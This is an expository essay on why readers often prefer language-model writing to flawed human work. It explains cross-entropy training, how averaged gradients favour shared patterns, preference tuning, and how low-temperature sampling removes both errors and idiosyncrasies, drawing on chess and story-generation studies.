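# Why audiences often prefer the output of trained AI models to flawed human work

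## What the claim says and the terms it needs

When readers compare texts without knowing who wrote them, they often choose a language model's over a person's. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), for instance, college-educated readers favoured AI excerpts for the quality of the writing, while graduates of creative writing programmes strongly favoured the human ones. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of human writing, and at that stage its only task is to match what people wrote. Readers' preference for its output may therefore seem surprising, since, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) remark in *Transcendence*, one might expect a model that copies experts to equal them at best.

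One explanation is that a model that learns to imitate millions of writers may pick up what they have in common more readily than what sets any one of them apart. Later training for approval may strengthen this tendency, and readers may like the result because it is easy to take in. To test this explanation, we need some machine-learning vocabulary and careful definitions of "compelling" and "flawed".

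### What a language model computes

Models handle text as tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. For any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the text so far is "She put the letter in the" and only four continuations are possible.

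| Next token | Probability | Negative log probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| drawer | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.685 |
| envelope | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.247 |
| fire | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.062 |
| piano | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.007 |

The program writes by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and computing new probabilities for the next token. This is next-token prediction, and the program produces a whole story by repeating it many times.

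The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them. Training sets their values, and the training text supplies the answers. If the sentence in the training text goes on with "fire", the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "fire", here about 1.90. A probability of 1 would have cost nothing; a probability of 0.01 would have cost 4.6. Averaged over the training text, this penalty is the cross-entropy loss. (Cross-entropy has a more general definition, but Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, shows that it reduces to this logarithm when each position has one correct token.)

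Gradient descent lowers the loss. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of text, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with another batch. One step might raise the probability of "fire" from 0.150 to 0.151. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, those of the other words would fall by a total of 0.001.

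This procedure teaches a model to match how often writers use each word in a given place, not to choose the best or most common word. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those proportions. If one writer in twenty would hide the letter in the piano, the ideal probability of "piano" is 0.05. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that the predictor that minimises cross-entropy on the work of several experts is the average of those experts. A perfect imitator that draws from its unaltered probabilities would therefore make rare choices as often as people do. If a real model makes fewer of them, the cause must be imperfect learning, the way the program draws its tokens, or later training.

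A setting called temperature controls the draw. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula, which raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while higher values shrink the differences between them and lower values widen them. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability before rescaling, which produces the last column of the table: "drawer" rises from 50% to 68%, and "piano" falls from 5% to about 0.7%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks "drawer".

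The same logarithm serves to measure a finished text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, feed a story to a model one token at a time, note the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

surprise score = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i* | everything before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the story. A low score means a predictable text. Stories from the two base models in their study scored about 2 per token, roughly as if the scoring model had given each actual next token a one-in-seven chance. The score depends on the scoring model as well as the text, since another model would assign different probabilities. Opening tokens are hard to predict, so the score is also misleading for very short texts unless the writing prompt is placed before them. A story consisting of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 before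 Nik Khah and Bahreini corrected for this. With that correction, the score is a workable measure of typicality, meaning how close a work is to what is common for its kind.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has only learned to predict human text, and it makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. This is a reasonable prediction, because lists of quiz questions do continue that way. Developers turn a base model into an assistant in a series of later stages called post-training.

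Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, token by token, with the same loss as before. The model is still learning to imitate text, but from a much narrower body of it.

The next stage trains the model to produce answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to one prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes its training rule as favouring the preferred answer over the rejected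 one and limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that SFT teaches form and preference tuning teaches taste. A newer kind of training rewards answers that a program can check, such as code that passes a test. Lambert reports that leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of these methods. No program can check whether a poem is good, so the training signal for literary writing has to come from somebody's preferences or from a model that stands in for them.

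This already makes the preference for AI output a little less puzzling. During imitation, a model does well by giving high probability to what somebody wrote. During RLHF, it does well when a rater would approve of the whole answer, whether or not any person would have written it. There is no obvious reason why its answers couldn't get more approval than the writing in its training data. Türkoğlu cites an early case from OpenAI, whose raters preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a base model more than a hundred times its size. There were about 40 raters, most of them English speakers, so the result reflects the preferences of a rather particular group.

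### Four meanings of "compelling"

People who call AI writing compelling may mean any of four things, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others.

The most common experiment asks readers which of two texts they prefer. These choices are simple to collect, but a text that wins 60% of its pairs may be only slightly preferred in each pair it wins, and both texts may be dull. Rating quality on a scale partly solves this problem, since a reader can give two poor stories low marks. Neither method is a good measure of whether a text is absorbing, in the sense that the reader forgets their surroundings and wants to go on. A reader can find a story accomplished and still lose interest by the third page, which a test that uses one paragraph can't detect.

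Then there is belief: the reader accepts what the text claims. Türkoğlu warns that a match with human preferences does not establish that an answer is true, and a small survey illustrates the danger. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), the readers who thought an AI essay no worse than a human one also took its invented evidence for real research. Belief in a text's claims is different again from belief that a person wrote it. The annotators in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) judged a model's plain answers less human-like than real users' answers in 93% of comparisons, and preferred them in 60%. (They answered both questions on one screen, so one answer may have influenced the other.)

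The typicality explanation covers which of two texts people choose and how they rate a text's quality. It might also apply to absorption, but that would need separate evidence from longer texts.

### Errors and idiosyncrasies

"Flawed" also needs a careful definition. An error is a departure from the usual that its author would correct, while an idiosyncrasy is an unusual choice that its author would keep. Suppose a novelist gives a character a gambling debt in chapter two and never mentions it again. If the novelist would fix this once a friend pointed it out, the dropped thread is an error. Suppose a poet ends a line on the word "the", which delays the noun, and keeps the line break after an editor questions it. The line break is an idiosyncrasy. The distinction depends on the author's response, which may differ from the reader's taste, since many readers would never miss the debt and many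 would find the line break annoying.

Gradient descent and temperature both work on probabilities and have no access to the author's response. A process that makes rare choices rarer will therefore reduce line breaks on "the" along with misspellings and botched sentences. Zhang and colleagues developed their theory on chess, where this problem hardly arises because a game, unlike a poem, has a result, and a rare move that loses the game is plainly a blunder. Such blunders are errors by the definitions above, though Zhang and colleagues call them "idiosyncratic", meaning that different players make different ones.

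The explanation is harder to apply to the dropped thread than to the line break. A language model would assign a low probability to the line break where it occurs, but every sentence in the novel may be likely given the sentences before it, even though the debt is never paid. Nik Khah and Bahreini found something similar in three machine-written stories that contradicted themselves, where the text that the scoring model rated improbable was not concentrated in the sentences that broke the logic. So choosing likelier next words does not by itself fix a plot. A model may well drop fewer threads than a careless novelist, since most published stories return to theirs, but it would have to learn that as a pattern over whole stories. A story can also be fluent and predictable but boring.

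### Which human writer

Whether readers prefer AI writing to human writing depends on who the human writer is, as the explanation predicts. An average amateur makes many errors and comparatively few unusual choices that succeed, so a process that removes both should usually improve the writing. A trained professional's work has the opposite proportions. Editing has already caught most of the errors, so the process would largely remove choices the writer intended. Canonical authors are a less straightforward case. Their idiosyncrasies are famous, but their work also contains old vocabulary and forgotten references, and a reader today who doesn't know who wrote a poem may just find it difficult.

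The claim is easiest to believe for amateur writing. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked people to write a paragraph of opinion and then edit an AI version until it satisfied them. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI version to their own. For literature, *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) sorts six earlier comparisons by who wrote the human texts and who judged them. Average readers ranked AI above average writers and Shakespeare, while literary experts ranked professional writers above AI. None of the six had average readers judge professional work or experts judge amateur work, so these comparisons alone cannot show how much of the difference is due to the writers and how much to the judges.

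### The argument and what would refute it

In these terms, the explanation has three premises and a conclusion. The conclusion also becomes a premise when someone uses it to reason about what audiences will choose.

1. Training and sampling keep what many works share and drop individual deviations.
2. Optimising for approval pushes the output further towards the typical.
3. People tend to like what is typical and easy to process.
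4. So audiences who judge blind often prefer the model's output to human work.

People like surprise as well as ease, so this argument is not a proof. Its conclusion follows only where the gain in ease outweighs whatever the text loses when its deviations are removed. Each claim is still specific enough to be proved wrong.

The claim about training and sampling would fail if models, at the settings people use, made rare choices as often as human writers do. Researchers could test this by comparing the surprise scores of model and human writing under an unrelated model, and by measuring how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. If a model learned one author's habits as quickly as the conventions all authors share, that would count against the training half of the claim, though low temperature alone could still make rare choices less common.

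The premise about approval can be tested by comparing the same model's writing just before and just after RLHF or DPO. If the writing is no more typical afterwards, the premise is false. This holds however predictable the finished assistant is, since the whole shift may have happened during SFT, where the model copies answers and no rater compares them. An earlier step in the argument could also fail if raters turn out not to prefer the more familiar of two equally correct answers.

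Psychologists use the term processing fluency for the ease with which a person perceives or understands something. According to the third premise, this ease and the typicality that helps produce it tend to make people like a work more. It would be evidence against the premise if readers compared works of equal quality and liked the less typical one as much or more. The word "tend" allows for a minority of dissenters, including experts, but not for dissent by most ordinary readers. Works of equal quality are hard to obtain for this comparison. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get less predictable stories out of a small model without making them worse, but too many of the stories were incoherent for the comparison to go ahead.

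The conclusion would be wrong if readers who didn't know which text was human chose the human one half the time or more, with the human comparator fixed in advance. Results from readers who do know don't test it directly, because labels alone move judgements towards human work, as *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) found. The conclusion could also be true while the explanation is false. Readers might choose AI texts because they are longer, more cheerful or free of misprints, and typicality might have little to do with it. Repeated findings that readers prefer AI texts would not settle whether typicality is the reason. It would be more informative to match human and AI texts for how easy they are to read and see whether the preference shrinks.

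## Why gradient descent learns what texts share before what sets them apart

Each step of gradient descent usually draws on a batch of many texts. Every text has its own gradient, a list of how steeply its loss would change with each weight, and the step follows the average of these gradients:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here g₁ to gₘ are the gradients of the m texts, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) point out in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* that training examples interact only in this step. So if gradient descent favours what texts have in common, the averaging of the gradients should be the cause.

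### What averaging does to 1,000 texts

Suppose each text's gradient has two parts. The shared part has size 1 and points the same way for every text. It might make a capital letter more likely after a full stop, for example. The private part has size 3 and points in a different random direction for each text, making that text's odd choices more likely. A model trained on a single text would therefore mostly learn that text's odd choices.

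If each text's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a unique part of length 3, averaging 1,000 gradients leaves the shared part at 1, because it is the same for every text. In a model with billions of weights, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, so by Pythagoras the sum of the 1,000 unique parts has length √(1,000 × 3²), or about 95. Dividing by 1,000 gives an average of length 0.095. For n texts, that length is 3/√n.

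| Texts in the batch | Shared part | All private parts together | One text's private part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.003 |

In the average of four texts' gradients, the private parts together still outweigh the shared part. With 1,000 texts, the shared part is more than ten times as large as all the private parts together and over 300 times as large as any one of them. A step along this average lowers each text's loss roughly in proportion to the overlap between that text's gradient and the average. The shared part contributes 1 × 1 to this overlap and the private part 3 × 0.003, so about 99% of the improvement on each text comes from what it shares with the others.

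The example is too simple in two ways. First, the shared part of the gradient shrinks as the model learns it. Once the model puts capitals after full stops as often as it should, that pattern needs no more correction, and private parts make up most of the remaining gradient. Averaging therefore explains why the model learns shared patterns first, but it doesn't imply that the model never learns private ones. Second, developers usually train language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that a gradient then matters only if it is large relative to that history. The ratios in the table therefore may not carry over to the weights of a real model.

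### The coherent gradients hypothesis

The idea that averaging makes networks learn common patterns goes back to *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020). Chatterjee argued that similar examples have similar gradients, so the sum is strongest in the directions that help many examples at once, and the weights change fastest in those directions. The goal was to explain why a network large enough to memorise randomly labelled images still finds general patterns when the labels are real.

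The tests used small networks and images of handwritten digits. Chatterjee shuffled the labels of between a quarter and all of the images, so a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. The gradients from correctly labelled 7s reinforce one another when averaged, while the gradient from a mislabelled 7 gets little reinforcement. As the hypothesis predicts, the networks learned the correct labels faster, although they eventually fitted all of them. In a second experiment, Chatterjee capped the most extreme gradients for each weight before adding them up. When at least 2% were capped at each end, accuracy on the training images never rose above the share of labels that were correct, so the network apparently no longer memorised most of the shuffled ones.

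The second experiment is better evidence than the first because altering the proposed cause changed the effect, but handwritten digits are very different from novels. Chatterjee also measured the gradients of correctly and wrongly labelled images directly, and described the difference as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so". Chatterjee and Zielinski later called the link between aligned gradients and generalisation "complicated", as quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022).

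In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images, some of which had random labels. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had fitted the random labels, and then fell. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) studied which patterns networks learn first. For language, they took copies of the Pythia models saved throughout training and tested them on two kinds of nonsense text. One kind reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens, and the other also reproduced the frequencies of pairs. The models reached their first low point in loss sooner on the single-token nonsense. They then got worse at both kinds for a while, presumably because they had begun to rely on richer patterns that the nonsense lacked.

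Single-token frequencies are simple patterns that every text exhibits, so this experiment can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of commonness. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how models change during training, suggests that the real bias may just be towards patterns that occur disproportionately often. Such a bias would be enough for an explanation based on typicality.

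### The same order in language models

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) followed language models through training in much finer detail than earlier work, using 1,418 saved copies of models with up to 12 billion weights. Early in training, the probability a model gives a word mostly follows how common the word is. Later it follows how often the word comes after the preceding one, then after the preceding two, and so on. Three simple measures (a word's frequency, its frequency after the previous four words, and its closeness in meaning to the context) explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions at a peak early in training. After the first few dozen steps, they always explained at least half, even in the largest models.

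Michaelov and colleagues also found that models, especially smaller ones, continued to give common words a higher probability than five-word sequences alone would predict. This looks like a lasting bias toward typical words, but I would not rely heavily on that reading.

Most five-word sequences are rare or absent even in a huge collection of text. When there are so few examples, a word's general frequency is a sensible guide to prediction, and it seems an ideal predictor would use it too.

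In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its particular place in a text, over more than 110 training runs. A typical token's loss stayed flat, dropped over a short stretch of training, and flattened out again. The drop came early for many tokens, later for progressively fewer, and never for some. Its timing was much the same across training runs with different random seeds, so it depends mainly on the text. The timing was also consistent with models learning frequent tokens first.

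Other experiments find something similar above the level of single words. On an artificial grammar, the models in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) first treated all the words in a broad class alike and only later distinguished between them. If natural language works the same way, a model learns that a noun belongs in a certain place before it learns which noun a particular writer would put there. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), models choosing between two entities went through an early phase of picking whichever had appeared more often in training, regardless of the right answer.

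None of these studies measures the averaging itself. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They recorded how the loss on each token changed between two points in training, and calculated how far the gains and losses cancelled:

cancellation = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the |changes|

A cancellation of 0 means that every token improved, and a value near 1 means that improvements on some tokens came at the expense of others. As learning slowed down, cancellation rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The share of the change that remained after cancellation fell from a half to a twentieth, while the average size of the changes fell by only a third. The gradients opposed one another strongly from the start. In real models, then, improving on one text can make others worse, unlike in the worked example, where the parts unique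 to each text are at right angles.

### Why a model does not write the average story

Rare choices keep their share of the probability despite this competition, at least in a model that has learned well. In the earlier example, one writer in twenty hides the letter in the piano. Suppose the model already gives "piano" its correct probability of 0.05. Each text that contains "piano" pushes the word's logit (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) up with a strength of 0.95, and each of the others pushes it down with a strength of 0.05. On average, every twenty texts produce one upward push of 0.95 and nineteen downward pushes that also add up to 0.95, so the pushes cancel exactly and "piano" stays at 5%.

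A model that predicted a number and was trained to minimise squared error would output the average of its training data. Suppose that half of all stories with a certain opening reunite the lovers after 2 years, and half after 40. The model would guess 21 years, although none of the stories ends that way. People often say that language models also output an average, but language models are not trained to predict a number with the least squared error.

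Language models train on cross-entropy, which treats "2" and "40" as separate options. If the model gives "2" a probability of p, its average loss is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = ½, where it equals 0.69; a model that put 90% on "2" would have a loss of 1.20. The trained model therefore writes each ending half the time and never writes 21. After writing "40", it predicts the rest of the story from there, so the lovers can be suitably old. The model averages the writers' probabilities, and the resulting mixture still contains every ending. A low temperature or a majority vote over several drafts would change these proportions, but those are applied after training.

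A model that has learned only what writers share would misplace unusual choices without making them rarer overall. Suppose one novelist wrote all the 40-year reunions. A model that hasn't yet learned to recognise this novelist's stories will give every story with that opening an even chance of either ending. It will write as many 40-year reunions as before, but put half of them in the wrong writer's work. The order of learning supports the first premise in one respect, since models learn individual habits late, but it does not by itself explain why a model's writing would contain fewer rare choices than people's.

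### Memorised passages and rare patterns

Models also learn some texts word for word, even when the wording is peculiar. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) cites commercial models that can recite much of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words. In its own experiments with random strings of two symbols, large models could memorise a string after seeing it once.

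When a text appears many times in the training data, its many gradients agree, so in the terms of the worked example it is no longer private. Models also memorise some passages that occur only a few times. Eichin and colleagues compared the two cases in Pythia. For passages that occurred more than five times, updates from other texts kept undoing what the model had learned, and repetition restored it. The rarer memorised passages lay in directions that updates from other texts hardly affected. In the worked example, too, each private part shrinks to 0.003, but nothing reverses it, so even a change that small can last.

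Eichin and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that models learn patterns first and memorise later. By step 10,000, the one-billion-weight Pythia model already guessed more than 80% of the tokens in passages that it would eventually memorise, and its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at about the same time. They studied only 32 passages of each kind, but the overlap is evidence against a strict order. However, some text that seems memorised is just common enough to guess. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), up to 90% of the four-token names that models reproduced correctly at the end of a passage failed a stricter test of memorisation, mostly for this reason.

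Learning a rare pattern differs from learning a rare passage because the model has to recognise the pattern in texts it hasn't seen. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) mixed made-up tasks into ordinary training text. One task gave 100 tokens a hidden order, and each example showed two of them with a label that depended on how they ranked. Task frequency ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. Models learned the more frequent tasks first, and only the larger models learned the rare ones well enough to handle new pairs.

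This seems to happen because each example of the rare task changes a small model's weights slightly, and updates from ordinary text overwrite the change before the next example arrives. In a larger model, ordinary text interferes much less, so the changes accumulate. The largest model in the study had 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so leading models can probably learn much rarer patterns.

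An author's habits are patterns of this kind. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 texts in the worked example are by a poet who uses dashes everywhere, and the dashes contribute a part of size 3 to each of those texts' gradients. These 20 parts point the same way, so they add 20 × 3/1,000, or 0.06, to the average. That is 20 times as much as a quirk of the same size in one text would add, but far less than the part of size 1 that all the texts share. If the poet's name appears above the poems, the model can learn to predict dashes after that name and not elsewhere. The made-up tasks are the closest parallel, since their unusual pairs of tokens signal what follows much as a name would, but Huang and colleagues did not test authors' habits.

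How widely an error is shared also affects whether a model learns it. A base model will learn to reproduce a misspelling that thousands of people make, in the right sort of text, while a slip that one writer made once leaves almost no trace. The poet's dashes fall somewhere in between. A large model may learn them well and still seldom use them, because a prompt that names no author doesn't make dashes more likely than they are in writing generally. Fine-tuning on that poet alone would change this, since every training text would then have them.

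## How low-temperature sampling removes individual errors, and individual choices with them

Sampling at a temperature below 1 could explain why a model's writing would contain fewer rare choices than people's, which the order in which the model learns doesn't explain. Zhang and colleagues showed that at a low temperature a model can outperform everyone it imitates, an effect they call transcendence. But the calculation that removes the writers' errors also removes choices they made on purpose.

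### Why plain imitation cannot beat the best expert

The theory starts with experts who respond to situations, and a reward for each response. In chess, the situation is a position, the response is a move, and the reward might be the chance of winning afterwards. The model learns from all the experts in equal proportion, has unlimited data, and learns their average probabilities exactly. Transcendence means the model earns a higher average reward on a test than the best expert does.

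A model that draws from its unaltered probabilities cannot achieve this. Suppose one player finds the best move 60% of the time and another finds it 40% of the time. Each draw from the model amounts to picking one of the two players at random and making that player's move, so the model finds the best move 50% of the time. With k experts whose average rewards are R₁ to Rₖ, the general result is:

model's reward = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, Rₖ

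An average is never larger than the largest number that went into it, and this is the whole proof.

It does rely on the equal proportions. Real writers choose their subjects, and lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, dropped this assumption and found that plain imitation can beat the best expert if people write more about what they know. The model answers legal questions mostly as a lawyer would and questions about codes mostly as a cryptographer would. This effect, which they call skill selection, doesn't require a low temperature and doesn't remove any writer's quirks.

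### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose that at some point in a sentence 70% of writers pick the right word, and six wrong words get 5% each. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so the probability of the right word becomes

0.70² / (0.70² + 6 × 0.05²) = 0.49 / 0.505 ≈ 0.97

The improvement is much larger over a whole passage. If the passage contains 20 such places, a model that samples from the unaltered probabilities has a 0.70²⁰, or 0.08%, chance of getting them all right. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance is about 55%, which is higher than for any single writer in this example.

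As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable response, as if the experts had voted. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the winner of this vote earns a higher average reward than the best expert, then so does the model at every low enough temperature. (Their formula applies an exponential to the probabilities where the usual one raises them to a power. The intermediate values differ, but the same response wins in the end.)

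Low-temperature sampling has been called a majority vote, but the winner needs only more votes than any rival. Suppose ten players face a position with 20 legal moves. One knows the best move and the other nine guess at random. The best move gets 14.5% of the probability and every other move gets 4.5%, so the one player who knows the best move decides the vote. A model can also outperform a single expert who makes random mistakes, because it can learn what that person usually does and leave out the mistakes.

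### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million weights on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without a picture of the board, the rules or any information about how good the players were. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program set to three of its weaker levels, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

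At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of about 1500. As predicted, they surpassed their training data only at low temperatures. The 1500 model did not surpass its data at any temperature.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. In the 1000 model's games, the moves it made at a temperature of 0.001 gave it an average winning chance of 40.0%, compared with 37.8% for the moves it would have sampled at a temperature of 1. In some positions the difference was more than five percentage points. This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering. The model was still no master at low temperature, where its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%.

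From about move 16 until the endgame, nearly every position in the data occurs only once. Most of these moves therefore can't come from a literal vote among players who faced the same position, so the model must have learned what players do in similar positions.

Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its data lacked diversity. In common positions, players' moves varied most in the 1000 data, less in the 1300 data, and least in the 1500 data. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who blunders at random, and a vote can remove random blunders. But if players rated 1500 mostly have the same gaps in their knowledge, a vote can't fill them. This is plausible, but three models are not much evidence for it. The other two models also stopped at about 1500, so that may be as well as a network of this size can play without the board position as input.

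### Errors that many people share

Abreu and colleagues tested the role of diversity more directly by controlling the errors. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and gave each simulated expert some of the true facts and plausible falsehoods in place of the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on paragraphs that the experts "wrote". With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, models trained this way did about as well as an individual expert. Experts who knew a fact all gave the same answer, while the rest gave various false ones, so the true answer was usually the most common even though most experts were wrong.

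People often make the same mistake, and low-temperature sampling makes a mistake more frequent when most writers share it. If 55% of writers put "free reign" where "free rein" is correct, a model that reproduces that rate at a temperature of 1 will make the misspelling 60% of the time at 0.5 and every time at zero.

Skill selection offers some protection here, because the people who know better may write more on the subject. In another of these simulations, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the models were almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. A model may also combine different experts' knowledge to answer questions that no single expert could, which Abreu and colleagues call skill generalisation. On questions that required one fact from each of two experts, a model scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple guessing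 strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it scored over 60%. A reader might therefore prefer an AI text for its breadth of knowledge, which would have little to do with typicality.

### The same calculation applied to an ending

Now suppose that 40% of writers give a certain story a plain ending, in which the lovers marry. The other 60% each want something less expected, and 60 different endings get 1% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the plain ending becomes

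0.40² / (0.40² + 60 × 0.01²) = 0.16 / 0.166 ≈ 0.96

Most of the writers chose an unusual ending, but the model would now write one less than 4% of the time.

| | Leading option at temperature 1 | Each rival at temperature 1 | Leading option at 0.5 | Each rival at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right word against six wrong ones | 70% | 5% | 97% | 0.5% |
| Plain ending against 60 unusual ones | 40% | 1% | 96% | 0.06% |

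The formula squares the odds between any two options, whether the less likely one is an error, like the wrong words, or an idiosyncrasy, like the unusual endings. The right word's lead over each wrong one grows from 14:1 to 196:1, and the plain ending's lead over each unusual one grows from 40:1 to 1,600:1. In this example the formula suppresses the idiosyncrasies more than the errors. We can expect this in general, because many writers make the same common mistake but few make the same original choice, so each original choice has a low probability to begin with.

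The example treats an ending as a single choice, but a model writes an ending one token at a time and applies the temperature to each token. Low temperature therefore favours the most likely next token, which may not lead to the most likely ending. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) gives a formula for sharpening whole texts, and its results can differ greatly from those of this token-by-token procedure. Suppose the plain ending starts with "So" and all 60 unusual ones start with "But", so that the model first chooses between "So" at 40% and "But" at 60%. A temperature of 0.5 raises "But" to 69% and lowers the plain ending to 31%, while the 60 unusual endings remain equally likely. The figure of 96% is correct only if each ending starts with a different token.

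### From chess to prose

Stockfish can estimate how good a chess move is, but for a story, somebody has to decide what counts as a reward. Zhang and colleagues also tried lower temperatures on language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the answers improved. Those questions have correct answers, though, so they are closer to chess than to fiction.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a base model finish children's stories, write lines of poetry and solve practical problems with household objects, at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Higher temperatures produced more short word sequences that never occur in the training data. Beyond a certain temperature, which differed between tasks, quality scores dropped enough to outweigh this gain in originality.

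The scores came from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and agreed moderately well with human ratings. A story earned points for relevance, coherence, consistency with its opening, correct grammar and a logical conclusion, but not for style or surprise. On a scale like this, errors lower a story's score but successful idiosyncrasies don't raise it, so lower temperatures have a built-in advantage.

Human readers gave a similar verdict in a very small test by Nik Khah and Bahreini. In 19 of 20 pairs of stories, the one written at a temperature of 1.3 was less predictable than the one written at 1.0. The two researchers read four of the pairs without knowing which temperature had been used for each story, and scored each story from 1 to 5 for being coherent, complete and faithful to its prompt. All four stories written at 1.0 got a 5. Those written at 1.3 got 2, 3, 4 and 4.

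Other evidence suggests that temperature has less influence on stories than the worked examples imply. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) found that stories generated at higher temperatures were slightly more novel and moderately more incoherent. They found no relationship between temperature and how typical the stories were, and the first premise depends on there being one.

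The answer may depend on how much variety the model has left. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared versions of one model, OLMo 3 7B, from different stages of post-training. They took a story by one version and asked which of two other stories had the more similar plot, where one came from the same version and the other from a different version or a person. After SFT alone, the story from the same version won 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 77% at a temperature of 1. Low temperature did make this version repeat its plots. After preference tuning, changing the temperature made little difference. (A small model did the judging and agreed with human judges 77% of the time, so the exact figures are rough.)

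### Why the most probable text is dull

Although a low temperature removes errors, researchers found early on that a temperature of zero doesn't give the best prose. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had a version of GPT-2 continue web pages for up to 200 tokens, using different ways of choosing the tokens. They reported perplexity, which is the exponential of the surprise score, so the table converts it back to the surprise score. A passage counts as a loop if it ends with the same phrase at least three times.

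| Source of the text | Surprise score | Passages that end in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, always the most probable token | 0.41 | 73.7% |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.7, 40 most probable tokens only | 1.25 | 8.9% |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.9 | 2.33 | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, unaltered probabilities | 3.12 | 0.2% |
| People | 2.52 | 0.3% |

Nearly three quarters of the passages generated at a temperature of zero ended in a loop. The model gave a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred, so a loop was hard to leave once it had started.

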